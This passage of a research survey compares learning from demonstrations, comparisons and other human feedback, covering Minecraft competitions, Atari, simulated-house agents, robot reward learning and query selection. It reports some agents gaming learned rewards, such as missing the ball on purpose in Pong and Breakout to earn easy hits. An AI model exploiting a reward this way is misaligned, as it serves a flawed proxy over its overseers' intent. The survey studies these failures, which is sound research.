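NotYourRL planned to combine demonstrations and comparisons, but ran short of time and generated the comparisons automatically. Their program ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's clips above random behaviour, and later moments above earlier ones. The resulting reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy but didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left the model out. A model can learn to tell a human player from a clumsy agent without learning what makes a good waterfall. The team thought real human judgments would probably have worked better.

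The organisers focused the second competition on feedback and named it for fine-tuning from human feedback. Teams had over 600 hours of demonstrations and could start from VPT, a network that OpenAI had trained on online videos of people playing Minecraft. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The winning team, GoUp, used scripts for the parts of each task that people could describe and machine learning for the rest. UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the person had done next. It searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if the two situations had become too different. The voggite team gave more weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring water.

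The two entries built around comparisons, KAIROS and KABasalt, finished 0.04 and 0.06 below the cloning baseline, gaps too small to show that comparisons did any harm. Both teams won research prizes for their ideas. The KABasalt team had to spend much of its effort making reinforcement learning software work with VPT. Every entry was far behind the two expert human players, who scored 2.17 and 2.43.

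These competitions support the practical case for demonstrations, but they weren't a fair test of demonstrations against human feedback. The organisers supplied demonstrations in bulk, while a team that wanted feedback had to build its own way of collecting it and could use at most ten hours of it when the organisers retrained its agent. A house-building attempt could last 12 minutes, so ten hours would be enough to watch only 50 pairs of full-length attempts side by side. The winning teams also put their own knowledge of the tasks into scripts. With plenty of demonstrations and limited time, teams got further by improving how they used the demonstrations than by adding feedback, and plain cloning left a lot of room for improvement.

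### Getting more from demonstrations in language models

Language models usually learn from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning on examples of good answers. Some researchers have got more out of the same examples by using them to generate comparisons that no person has to judge.

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), first titled *Show, Don't Tell*, introduces DITTO, a method meant to make a model write like a particular person using fewer than ten samples. DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on the samples. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts. DITTO assumes that the person's text is better than anything the model has written, and that the model's later attempts are better than its earlier ones. An algorithm called direct preference optimisation adjusts the model to fit these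 comparisons without a separate reward model, and the model then writes new answers for the next round.

Researchers tested DITTO on 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, with seven training texts for each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the writer. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, against 65% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts. In a second test, 16 people each supplied four sample emails and then judged new ones without knowing which method had written them. DITTO won 68.8% of these comparisons and ordinary fine-tuning won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the sample emails in its prompt, and 46.9% when participants wrote their own instructions. Many of the participants were PhD students with experience of prompting, so even fairly skilled users got better results by showing the model what they wanted than by describing it.

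When the researchers generated all of the model's inferior answers at the start, instead of generating new ones during training, DITTO's win rate on the emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. Part of DITTO's advantage over cloning therefore comes from data about the model's current behaviour, although nobody had to judge that behaviour.

Shaikh and colleagues also report that demonstrations were about ten times as sample-efficient as comparisons for an individual user. Sample efficiency doesn't account for time, and writing an email takes much longer than choosing between two. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft, but they often rewrote nearly half of it.

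The same paper challenges the claim that an agent that learns from demonstrations can't surpass its teacher. It proves that DITTO can do so under certain conditions, because the method infers a reward and the best policy for that reward may be better than the demonstrator. But this requires the demonstrator to fall short of the best possible performance, while the method's comparisons assume that the demonstrator is already the best. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect DITTO to surpass its teacher when that assumption holds.

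Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, train a separate reward model to score the demonstrations above the current policy's answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the policy on that reward, with a KL penalty that discourages it from moving too far from the fine-tuned model they started with. The improved policy supplies new answers for the reward model to rank below the demonstrations, and the two steps repeat.

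Researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using 10,000 summaries written by a model with 6.9 billion. GPT-4 preferred the small model's summaries to the large model's 24% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, and 33% after the new method. But the large model had itself learned from human preferences, so its demonstrations already reflected human judgments. The experiment shows that a model can learn more from good examples with the new method, but not whether people could have written equally good examples without those judgments.

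They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraChat, a set of example conversations. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.60 after two rounds. A rival method called SPIN, which also learns from demonstrations alone but has no separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round and then fell to 3.29. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 69.8%. But accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, slightly worse than guessing, possibly because the conversations contained few examples of the choices those questions test.

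Both methods lose the main safety advantage of pure imitation, because they train the policy to do well on a reward inferred from the demonstrations. If that reward is wrong, further training can make the policy worse. Shaikh and colleagues found that DITTO's performance declined after more than six rounds, probably because the model was overfitting to its handful of examples.

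## The case for using both

DITTO and similar methods extract comparisons from demonstrations without asking anyone to judge the agent. Other researchers ask people for both demonstrations and feedback. They argue that demonstrations should come first, because an agent that can already do part of a task gives an evaluator something worth judging, and that feedback should follow, because an evaluator can correct what the agent learned badly from the demonstrations and reward behaviour better than anything the demonstrator did.

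To fully support this position, an experiment has to show that combining demonstrations and feedback works better than using either alone. Many experiments compare the combination with only one of them.

### Meeting halfway

In Christiano's example of stacking blocks, a slow robot can't usefully copy a fast person, because the person never shows it how to stack the blocks slowly. In another essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway* on Arbital, he suggests changing the demonstrations. If the person takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, the robot can copy the person and succeed.

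He imagines a game with three players. Hugh, a person, always completes the task but tries to do it as the machine would. Arthur, an AI system, tries to act like Hugh. Eva, a second AI system, observes what each of them did and guesses which was which. With the blocks, Eva could at first recognise Hugh by his speed and Arthur by the fallen pile, so Hugh would learn to slow down and Arthur would learn to keep the pile standing. Training rewards Arthur only for passing as Hugh, not for results in the world, so the scheme keeps much of the safety that makes imitation attractive.

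However, Arthur can learn a task only if he and Hugh can both do it in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the scheme can't teach Arthur to move at all. Hugh also has to work out how Eva tells him from Arthur, so her guesses must be detailed or clear enough for a person to learn from. Christiano expected the training to take a lot of labour, and he offered no experiments. Researchers have instead tested a simpler arrangement, in which people demonstrate the task in their own way and then judge the agent's attempts.

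### A cloned start on Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to the method that Christiano and colleagues used on Atari games in 2017. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, or 12 to 84 minutes of play. Their agent used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Training began with behavioural cloning on the recordings, which pushed the estimates for the tester's actions above those for the alternatives.

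The cloned policy then played the game, and the algorithm cut its play into 25-step clips and paired them at random. An annotator compared 500 pairs, and the reward model trained on the answers. Next, the policy trained again on the recordings of the tester's play. Q-learning needs a reward at every step, and the reward model could now supply rewards that were better than random numbers.

After this preparation, the main loop ran 500 times. In each round the agent played for 100,000 steps, with an extra term in its loss that kept it close to the tester's choices. The annotator compared some of the new clips, and the reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far. The annotator made most of the comparisons early, and by the end was making them at about one eleventh of the initial rate. A full run collected 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps, so the annotator saw less than 1% of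 what the agent did.

The researchers tested four setups:

- imitation, with the recordings and no reinforcement learning
- comparisons only
- demonstrations and comparisons together
- demonstrations and comparisons together, with automatic labels

To create the automatic labels, the algorithm paired each clip from the first 500 questions with a random clip of the tester's play and recorded the tester's clip as better. This added 1,000 comparisons without taking any human time. Each setup that used comparisons ran with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels.

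Six of the nine games had appeared in the 2017 experiments. In the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent that explores at random seldom finds any reward. Most runs used synthetic labels, and the researchers repeated each of these experiments three times. Contractors also supplied labels for runs that combined demonstrations and comparisons, using the two largest labeling schedules.

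### What each kind of data added

The table below gives average scores with 6,800 synthetic labels. The last column is for an agent that had the same demonstrations and trained on the game's true score.

| Game | The tester | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
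| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations made a large difference on Q\*bert and on the three games that are hard to explore. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels did better than an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The contractors gave about 750 labels an hour, so 6,800 labels would take about nine hours. The better agent needed about an hour and a half of labeling and 84 minutes of the tester's recorded play, or just under three hours in total. This is a larger reduction in human time than the halving that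 Ibarz and colleagues found to be typical. They also found that a fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, improved performance significantly, and that half of them worked about as well as the full set.

Demonstrations also protected against complete failure. Ibarz and colleagues put the scores from all the games on a common scale, from the score of a random agent to the best score that any setup achieved. On this scale, the lowest score for any game with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons was higher than the median score across games with 6,800 comparisons alone.

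The combination also beat imitation on most games, but the paper gives more than one count. The abstract and discussion both give seven of the nine games, and the discussion adds that about 1,000 comparisons were enough. The results section reports wins on every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and wins in every condition on six. The counts probably refer to different amounts of feedback, with the agent beating imitation on six games under every schedule, seven under the smallest, and eight under at least one.

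On Private Eye, adding comparisons to the demonstrations made the agent much worse. Points are so rare in that game that most pairs of clips contain none, and the synthetic annotator rates those pairs as equal. This left the reward model with little to learn from, and training on its scores probably undid some of what the agent had learned by imitation. The automatic labels solved this by marking the tester's play as better even when neither clip contained points. With them, the agent scored higher than the one trained on the true score.

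On Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance because the tester drove poorly compared with the trained agents and the agent kept imitating the tester. More labels improved the agent's score only when it had no demonstrations. On Breakout, the automatic labels hurt performance because they ranked the tester's mediocre play above anything the agent did at the start. The tester never used the best tactic, which is to knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it.

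Ibarz and colleagues report that their agents surpassed human performance on two games, Pong and Enduro. This is weaker support for combining the two kinds of data than it seems. The tester lost at Pong by eight points on average, and the agents trained on comparisons alone did as well on Pong and better on Enduro. Comparisons were enough to surpass the teacher on these games. (The Breakout agents in the table also beat the tester's average, but their scores varied a lot between runs and the researchers don't count that game.)

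On the four games where demonstrations helped most, the agent still scored below the tester who gave them. It reached 72% of the tester's average on Private Eye, 49% on Hero, 16% on Q\*bert and 9% on Montezuma's Revenge. The shortfall is partly due to the learning algorithm, since even an agent trained on the true score beat the tester only on Hero. The results show that comparisons can improve on a cloned policy, but not that starting from one helps an agent outperform the tester.

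Every setup failed on Seaquest. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent never learned to surface. The researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, which the agent could more than make up for by staying underwater longer and shooting enemies. Comparisons also don't record how much better one clip is than another, so they didn't show the agent how many more points it could earn by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface.

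The contractors' labels gave better results than the synthetic ones on only one game, Beamrider. The two gave similar results on most games, but the contractors' labels were clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Random mistakes explain part of the gap on Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also tried to steer the agent towards good habits, and their hints taught it the wrong goal. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing on purpose and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which did not lower the score, and the agent became passive.

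An evaluator's rewards for promising exploration did not replace demonstrations, though one might expect them to. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere, but the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive, unproductive behaviour. The demonstrations guided it more reliably because they showed a complete route to the points.

### Marking progress in a simulated house

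*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, applied the same idea to tasks that have no score. The agents had to follow spoken-style instructions and answer questions that people typed, in a simulated house full of furniture and toys.

The team first recorded pairs of people. One, the setter, gave instructions such as putting an orange duck on a bedroom shelf. The other, the solver, carried them out. Behavioural cloning on the solvers' actions and words produced an agent that was often competent. People then acted as setters for this agent in five-minute sessions. In some sessions a second person watched, took over when the agent failed, completed the task and handed control back.

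Raters watched recordings of these sessions from the solver's point of view and marked the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. Picking up the duck or entering the bedroom would earn a positive mark, while picking up something else, wandering into another room or saying something irrelevant would earn a negative one. The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes total about 30,000 hours.

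The raters didn't compare whole episodes because each had a different arrangement of the house, a different conversation and different tasks. If one agent counts the bananas in the pantry and another builds a tower out of books, it is hard to say which did better. Asking setters to repeat the same session with a different agent would not have fully solved this, because sessions that begin identically soon diverge. On a physical robot, somebody would also have to put every object back each time.

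Instead, the team compared different moments of the same episode. Their reward model, which they called an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model, assigns a utility U(t) to everything that has happened up to time t. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the utilities of two moments instead of the summed rewards of two clips. Training treats the later moment as preferred if every mark between the two is positive, and the earlier moment as preferred if every mark is negative. It skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them, and pushes the two utilities together if there are no marks.

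Suppose the utility is 0 before the agent picks up the duck and 2 afterwards. The model then gives the later moment an 88% chance of being better. A positive mark on the pick-up produces a loss of only 0.13. A negative mark, perhaps because the setter had asked for a different duck, produces a loss of 2.13, and training on it lowers the later utility.

The reward at each step is the change in utility, U(t+1) − U(t), so the rewards over an episode add up to the final utility minus the initial one. If the agent picks up the duck, drops it and picks it up again, the utility might go from 0 to 2, down to 0.5 and back to 2. The rewards still add up to 2, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the action, as long as the model lowers the utility when the duck falls. The team also tried training a model to predict the raters' marks directly and using its predictions as rewards. Agents trained this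 way did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than agents trained on changes in utility.

For reinforcement learning, the team recreated the start of a recorded session and replayed everything the setter had said and done while the agent acted freely. The policy began as a copy of the cloned one and kept training on both the human recordings and the reward. The replayed setter couldn't answer the agent's questions, so this was a poor way to teach conversation.

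On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, cloning stopped improving the agent after about 700,000 training updates, but adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. The combined method also beat cloning on the team's five other scripted tests, and beat a cloned network more than twice as large.

Agents trained directly on scores from the scripted tests did well on those tests but struggled when people gave them instructions. The team therefore relied more on human judgments. In one evaluation, each agent continued ten times from each of 162 situations, taken from sessions in which setters had tried to make the agent fail. People judged the agents with the combined training significantly more successful than the cloned agents.

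In the final, live evaluation, people gave an agent three or four instructions in five minutes and then reported whether the interaction had succeeded. The agent with combined training succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the cloned agent, and took less time. Abramson and colleagues put this at 93% of the success rate of people in the solver's role in some places and 92% in others, perhaps because of rounding. This implies that people succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time.

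The team also tested whether they could repeat the process. They asked setters to have the cloned agent build towers, collected 55,000 episodes, and trained a new agent on the raters' marks. They then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and used them to train a third. Each agent was better at building towers than the one before, and the third scored higher than people did. This was only one task, though, and across the study the gains were much larger for moving objects than for answering questions.

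These results are strong evidence that feedback can improve a cloned agent. They are weaker evidence about the value of demonstrations, because no agent in the study learned from feedback alone. They also don't show whether the raters' time would have been better spent recording more demonstrations. More cloning on the existing recordings had stopped helping, but new recordings, particularly of people rescuing the agent from its mistakes, might have improved it further.

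The raters had to recognise which steps led towards the goal, so they did some of the credit assignment themselves, as raters had on Enduro in 2017. Abramson and colleagues warn that this could make an agent short-sighted. If raters usually mark taking things off a shelf as a mistake, the agent may not clear a shelf even when the object it needs is at the back. Judging longer stretches of behaviour would avoid this but give the agent fewer judgments to learn from.

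### One demonstration and fifteen questions

The DeepMind teams could draw on simulators and large numbers of raters. For someone teaching a physical robot at home, it matters more whether combining demonstrations and feedback can work with very little data. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, a method designed to do this, which Bıyık and colleagues later extended.

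DemPref builds on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The robot has to learn the weights, *w*, of features such as the gripper's distance from its goal and from an obstacle. It first derives a probability distribution over the weights from the demonstrations:

$$P(w \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i} w \cdot \Phi(\xi_i)\Big)$$

Here Φ(ξᵢ) contains the feature totals of demonstration *i*, and β sets how much the robot trusts the demonstrator. All weights within a fixed size limit start out equally likely. The robot then shows pairs of trajectories to the person and updates the distribution after each answer.

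Suppose only two sets of weights are possible. The cautious set puts most value on avoiding the obstacle, and the eager set puts most value on reaching the goal. If a demonstration scores 2 under the cautious weights and 1 under the eager ones, and β is 1, the robot's estimate that the person has the cautious weights rises from 50% to 73%. The robot then shows one trajectory that reaches the goal by passing near the obstacle and another that stays away from both. The person picks the one that reaches the goal, a choice with a probability of 90% under the eager weights and 20% under the cautious ones. This single answer lowers the probability of the cautious weights to 38%, making the eager weights more likely despite the demonstration.

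Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people demonstrate, collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking questions first. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, because the robot doesn't influence it. But the robot chooses its questions based on what it already knows, so it can choose better ones after seeing a demonstration. In simulations, the robot learned consistently faster with the demonstration first, but the differences were small.

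Having a demonstration at all made a bigger difference. Without one, the robot needed 30 questions on a driving task, 35 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on reaching with a robot arm to learn the weights about as accurately as it did from one demonstration and ten questions. A program simulated the user in these tests.

Adding two demonstrations to the first helped on the landing task and, early on, in the driving task, but it slowed the robot's learning on the reaching task. Good demonstrations were harder to give with the robot arm, and several poor ones led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights, which the questions then had to correct.

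The researchers also ran a study in which 15 people, six of them with some robotics experience, taught a Fetch robot, which has a seven-jointed arm. The task was to move the robot's hand as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each participant used both inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations given by steering the arm with a keyboard, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because a simulated user had taught the robot about equally well with either method.

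After each method, the robot trained in simulation on the reward it had learned, then performed the task three times in a new arrangement of the objects. Participants were significantly more likely to say that the DemPref robot had done the task better and that they would choose DemPref to train a robot in future (p = 0.0201 for both questions). The robot that had learned from demonstrations alone often didn't reach for the goal. It had put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the robot in one of the test arrangements than during training.

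Real participants found the keyboard hard to use, and one described the demonstrations as difficult for someone who wasn't "kinetically gifted". This may explain why the two methods were about equal for a simulated user but not for real ones. However, participants didn't rate DemPref as significantly easier (p = 0.297). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants spent more than 11 minutes of the roughly 30-minute process waiting for 15 questions. One participant found it hard to understand the point of the questions.

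The study had only 15 participants, so it can't measure the size of the advantage precisely. No group taught the robot by comparisons alone, so the evidence that the demonstration helped comes from the simulations. The study does support using feedback as a correction, since 15 comparisons improved the result more than four extra demonstrations when the robot was hard to steer.

Palan and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the original demonstration among the options. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and whichever of the three ranks highest carries over to the next question. In simulated driving, this helped most when the first demonstration was poor. Ten questions then taught the robot as much as well over 25 without the change. When the first demonstration was good, ten questions taught it as much as about 20. The participants with the physical robot didn't use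 this version, although it would be expected to help demonstrators like them.

### Using the two together instead of in turn

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, describe the standard approach as training on demonstrations first, then refining with comparisons. They object that an agent may forget what it learned in the first stage, or never use information found only in the demonstrations. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also criticises methods that separate the two stages, and proposes a single-stage method in which comparisons help to decide how much weight to give each part of a demonstration.

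These researchers disagree about what each kind of data is good for. Bıyık and colleagues say that demonstrations give a rough idea of the reward and comparisons refine it. According to the single-stage proposal, demonstrations supply the fine detail and comparisons give a broad judgment of progress. Each description suits its own setting. DemPref has only a few weights to learn and can design a question around one of them. In the single-stage method, the comparisons already exist and cover whole trajectories, so a comparison doesn't show which steps made the difference, while a demonstration specifies every step.

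Brown and colleagues turn everything into rankings. Their method, LEOPARD, ranks good demonstrations above the agent's own behaviour and failed demonstrations below it. People can also rank the demonstrations against one another and compare pairs of the agent's clips. For each piece of behaviour, the reward model has to predict that a person would choose it over everything ranked below it. If a demonstration has a reward of 2 and two of the agent's attempts have rewards of 1 and 0, the predicted probability is

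$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.67$$

Training raises this probability by widening the gap between the demonstration and the attempts. As the agent improves, its new attempts join the ranking, so the demonstrations keep shaping the reward throughout training.

When data was limited, LEOPARD did significantly better than inverse reinforcement learning followed by comparisons, the researchers' version of the standard approach. It also beat an earlier method that combined the two. Using several kinds of feedback was often better than using the same amount of one kind. The researchers ran each experiment 16 times, but programs supplied all the demonstrations and judgments.

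Like DITTO, LEOPARD assumes that the agent never does better than a good demonstration. Ibarz and colleagues assumed this only of the agent's first attempts, and the automatic labels they based on it did harm on Breakout. LEOPARD also assumes it of everything the agent does later. Brown and colleagues' demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward, so they were hard to surpass. With a mediocre human demonstrator, LEOPARD could penalise the agent for the improvements that feedback is supposed to make possible.

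## Whether choosing the questions saves human effort

Advocates of interactive feedback expect an agent to need fewer answers if it chooses its own questions. To test this, researchers can give two copies of an agent the same number of answers, let one copy choose its questions, pick the other's at random, and compare their performance. Several research groups have run versions of this test, and the results depend heavily on the rule the agent uses to choose its questions.

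### Two ways to choose a question

Suppose the household robot has thousands of clips of itself clearing the table, and its owner will compare only a few pairs. One way to choose the pairs is by ensemble disagreement, which Christiano and colleagues used. They trained three reward models, each on a random resample of the comparisons collected so far. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions had the highest variance.

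Another way is to estimate how many bits of information about the reward each answer would supply. The robot keeps a set of rewards that might be the right one, predicts the owner's answer under each, and calculates the expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a question with two possible answers, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the owner will say. The robot subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if it knew the true reward *w*, averaged over the candidates for *w*. This remaining uncertainty reflects how unsure the owner would be.

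For example, four equally likely rewards might each correspond to a different speed at which the owner wants the robot to carry plates. The table shows the gain from different questions, with the variance of the four predictions for comparison.

| How the four rewards divide | Wrong answers | Information gain | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against two | None | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| Three against one | None | 0.81 bits | 0.19 |
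| Two against two | 5% | 0.71 bits | 0.20 |
| Two against two | 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.16 |
| The owner can't tell the clips apart | 50% | 0 bits | 0 |

If answers are reliable, a question that splits the four rewards evenly always eliminates two, so two such questions find the right one. A three-to-one split has a one-in-four chance of finding it immediately, but otherwise eliminates only one reward. If the owner answers an even-split question wrong 10% of the time, the answer would still be uncertain by 0.47 bits even if the true reward were known, so the question provides only 0.53 bits of information about the reward.

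### Questions that people cannot answer

The table also shows how choosing by disagreement can favour the harder question. The even split with 5% wrong answers has a higher variance than the reliable three-to-one split but supplies less information, because a few mistakes reduce the information gain sharply and barely reduce the variance.

Choosing questions by disagreement can also fail when the reward models use information that the evaluator can't see. In the 2017 robotics tasks, the reward models received the robot's actions as well as its observations, while the evaluators saw only video, which doesn't show the forces on the joints. Two reward models could therefore make confident, opposite predictions about clips that looked the same, and the evaluator would have to guess. Choosing by information gain doesn't automatically solve this problem, because it relies on a model of how people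 answer. If that model is overconfident, the robot will still ask questions that people can't answer.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, built such a model for robots whose reward depends on a handful of features. The model adds a third answer, "about equal", to the Bradley-Terry formula. With the setting they used, a person would say "about equal" 46% of the time if two trajectories were equally good, and 22% of the time if one trajectory's reward was higher by 2.

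They compared information gain with a popular rule called volume removal, which looks for the answer that would rule out the most candidate rewards. For a question with two answers, volume removal gives the score

$$1 - \bar{p}_1^2 - \bar{p}_2^2$$

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the candidates. If half of the rewards predict one answer with certainty and half predict the other, both averages are 0.5 and the score is 0.5, the highest possible. But if every reward predicts a coin toss, the averages and the score are exactly the same. A robot that followed this rule perfectly could show someone the same trajectory twice and ask which was better. Bıyık and colleagues observe that the rule works in practice because the search for the best question usually stops at one that is not the true maximum. Information gain gives identical trajectories a score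 of zero.

The robot uses the same approach to decide when to stop. The designer sets how much information each question must be expected to provide, perhaps based on the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no question meets its minimum. If the minimum is 0.6 bits, the robot would ask the reliable three-to-one question but not the even split with 10% wrong answers.

In simulations of four tasks, each with 100 simulated users, robots learned faster when questions were chosen by information gain than by volume removal. In the user studies, 15 people taught a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 taught a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). For the two simulated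 tasks, they also preferred the resulting behaviour (p < 0.05).

The user studies collected answers from real people and show that information gain is a better rule for choosing questions than volume removal. They don't show that choosing questions saves effort, because no group answered random questions. The simulations did include random questions, and information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

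### The Atari and simulated robotics studies

Christiano and colleagues compared choosing questions by disagreement with choosing them at random. They ran their method both ways with 700 synthetic labels on each robotics task and 5,500 on most of the Atari games, and averaged several runs. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They call it a crude approximation and say the ideal would be to choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answers. All of their agents that learned from human answers used disagreement, so their study doesn't show how well random questions would have worked with people.

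A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips with the same kind of uncertainty estimate was no better than choosing them at random, and that it slowed down the training of the reward model. They used random selection instead. The savings in human time that they report from adding demonstrations to comparisons therefore did not come from choosing the questions carefully.

Synthetic labels involve no guessing, so unanswerable questions can't be the main reason why choosing questions by disagreement did badly in the 2017 comparison. Disagreement among the three networks may be a poor guide to where the reward model is unreliable, because they were trained on overlapping samples of the same answers and can all make the same mistake. Trying to improve the reward model everywhere at once may also be a problem.

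### Asking about what the agent does now

A question can improve the reward model overall without helping the agent. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up blocks. If the rule for choosing questions selects clips about not harming people, the answers give useful information about the reward but don't teach the robot how to grasp a block.

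Algorithms that store their past experience and keep learning from it can easily end up asking about situations that the current policy seldom reaches, because disagreement tends to be high on old or unusual behaviour. Hu and colleagues first demonstrated this with an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal, using only eight comparisons. Choosing clips by disagreement or at random from the whole history often selected places the agent no longer visited. The agent learned faster when the questions were about its recent behaviour.

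They also give a mathematical reason to concentrate on the current policy. Suppose the reward model is wrong by ε on average in the situations that the policy visits. The resulting error in estimates of the policy's total future reward is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of each later step, and α is the error of the network that estimates future reward. If γ is 0.99, small errors in the reward can be multiplied by up to 100. Errors in situations that the policy never visits don't enter the formula at all. However, the formula covers only how well the algorithm can evaluate the current policy, and the agent may still need to learn about better behaviour that it hasn't tried.

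Their remedy is to choose clips at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. Their full method, QPA, also takes half of the policy's training data from recent behaviour and cuts each labelled pair of clips into many shorter pairs. The table compares QPA with PEBBLE, an earlier method that chose questions by disagreement. A program supplied all the answers, and the scores are averages over five runs.

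| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door (% success) | 3,000 | 80 | 84 | 100 |

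On two-legged walking, QPA did better with 60 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 150. Part of this improvement comes from changes QPA makes besides how it chooses questions, but PEBBLE also improved considerably on three tasks when the researchers changed only the choice of questions. On several simulated movement tasks, QPA did worse when 20% or 50% of its questions came from the agent's whole history.

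This is evidence for asking at the right time, but not for choosing questions based on the agent's uncertainty. QPA doesn't try to find informative questions among the recent trajectories, and it uses a single reward model, so it can't measure disagreement across an ensemble.

The misalignment also can't explain all the earlier failures. Hu and colleagues say that it doesn't arise in methods that learn only from the current policy's behaviour, which is how Christiano and colleagues trained their agents. Ibarz and colleagues stored old experience, but took the clips for each round from the agent's latest play. Choosing clips by disagreement had no advantage in either study, even though the clips were recent.

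### Choosing what to show a robot's user

The most direct evidence that choosing the questions can help real users comes from *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), whose method doesn't use comparisons. A robot showed one trajectory at a time, and the user replied with a sentence such as "move farther from the stove". Such a reply can carry more than one bit of information. If eight replies were equally likely, and the user's preferences fully determined which one they gave, the reply would supply three bits.

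To interpret the replies, the robot first learns from pairs of trajectories with sentences that describe how they differ. Two networks turn the trajectories and sentences into lists of numbers, and training aligns the numbers for each sentence with the difference between the numbers for its two trajectories. After a user says "move farther from the stove", the robot can add the numbers for that sentence to those for the trajectory it showed. The sum represents an imaginary, improved trajectory, which the reward model learns to score above the original. The model also learns that the requested change probably matters more to the user than other changes they could have requested.

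The active version chooses the trajectory for which the user's reply should be most informative. It uses the same formula as for comparisons, with a model of which sentence each kind of user would say. With simulated users, the robot learned faster from replies than from comparisons, and faster still when it chose which trajectories to show.

The researchers then ran studies with a physical robot that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan, with ten people in each. Learning from sentences improved users' ratings by 23.9% on average over learning from comparisons, and was 11.3% more time-efficient. Choosing which trajectories to show improved ratings by 8.31% over showing them at random. The studies were small and these percentages come from different comparisons, but letting people give richer answers seems to have helped more than choosing better questions. The method also took substantial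 work before any user was involved, since the researchers had to collect 321 robot trajectories to train the networks.

### Fewer labels for language models

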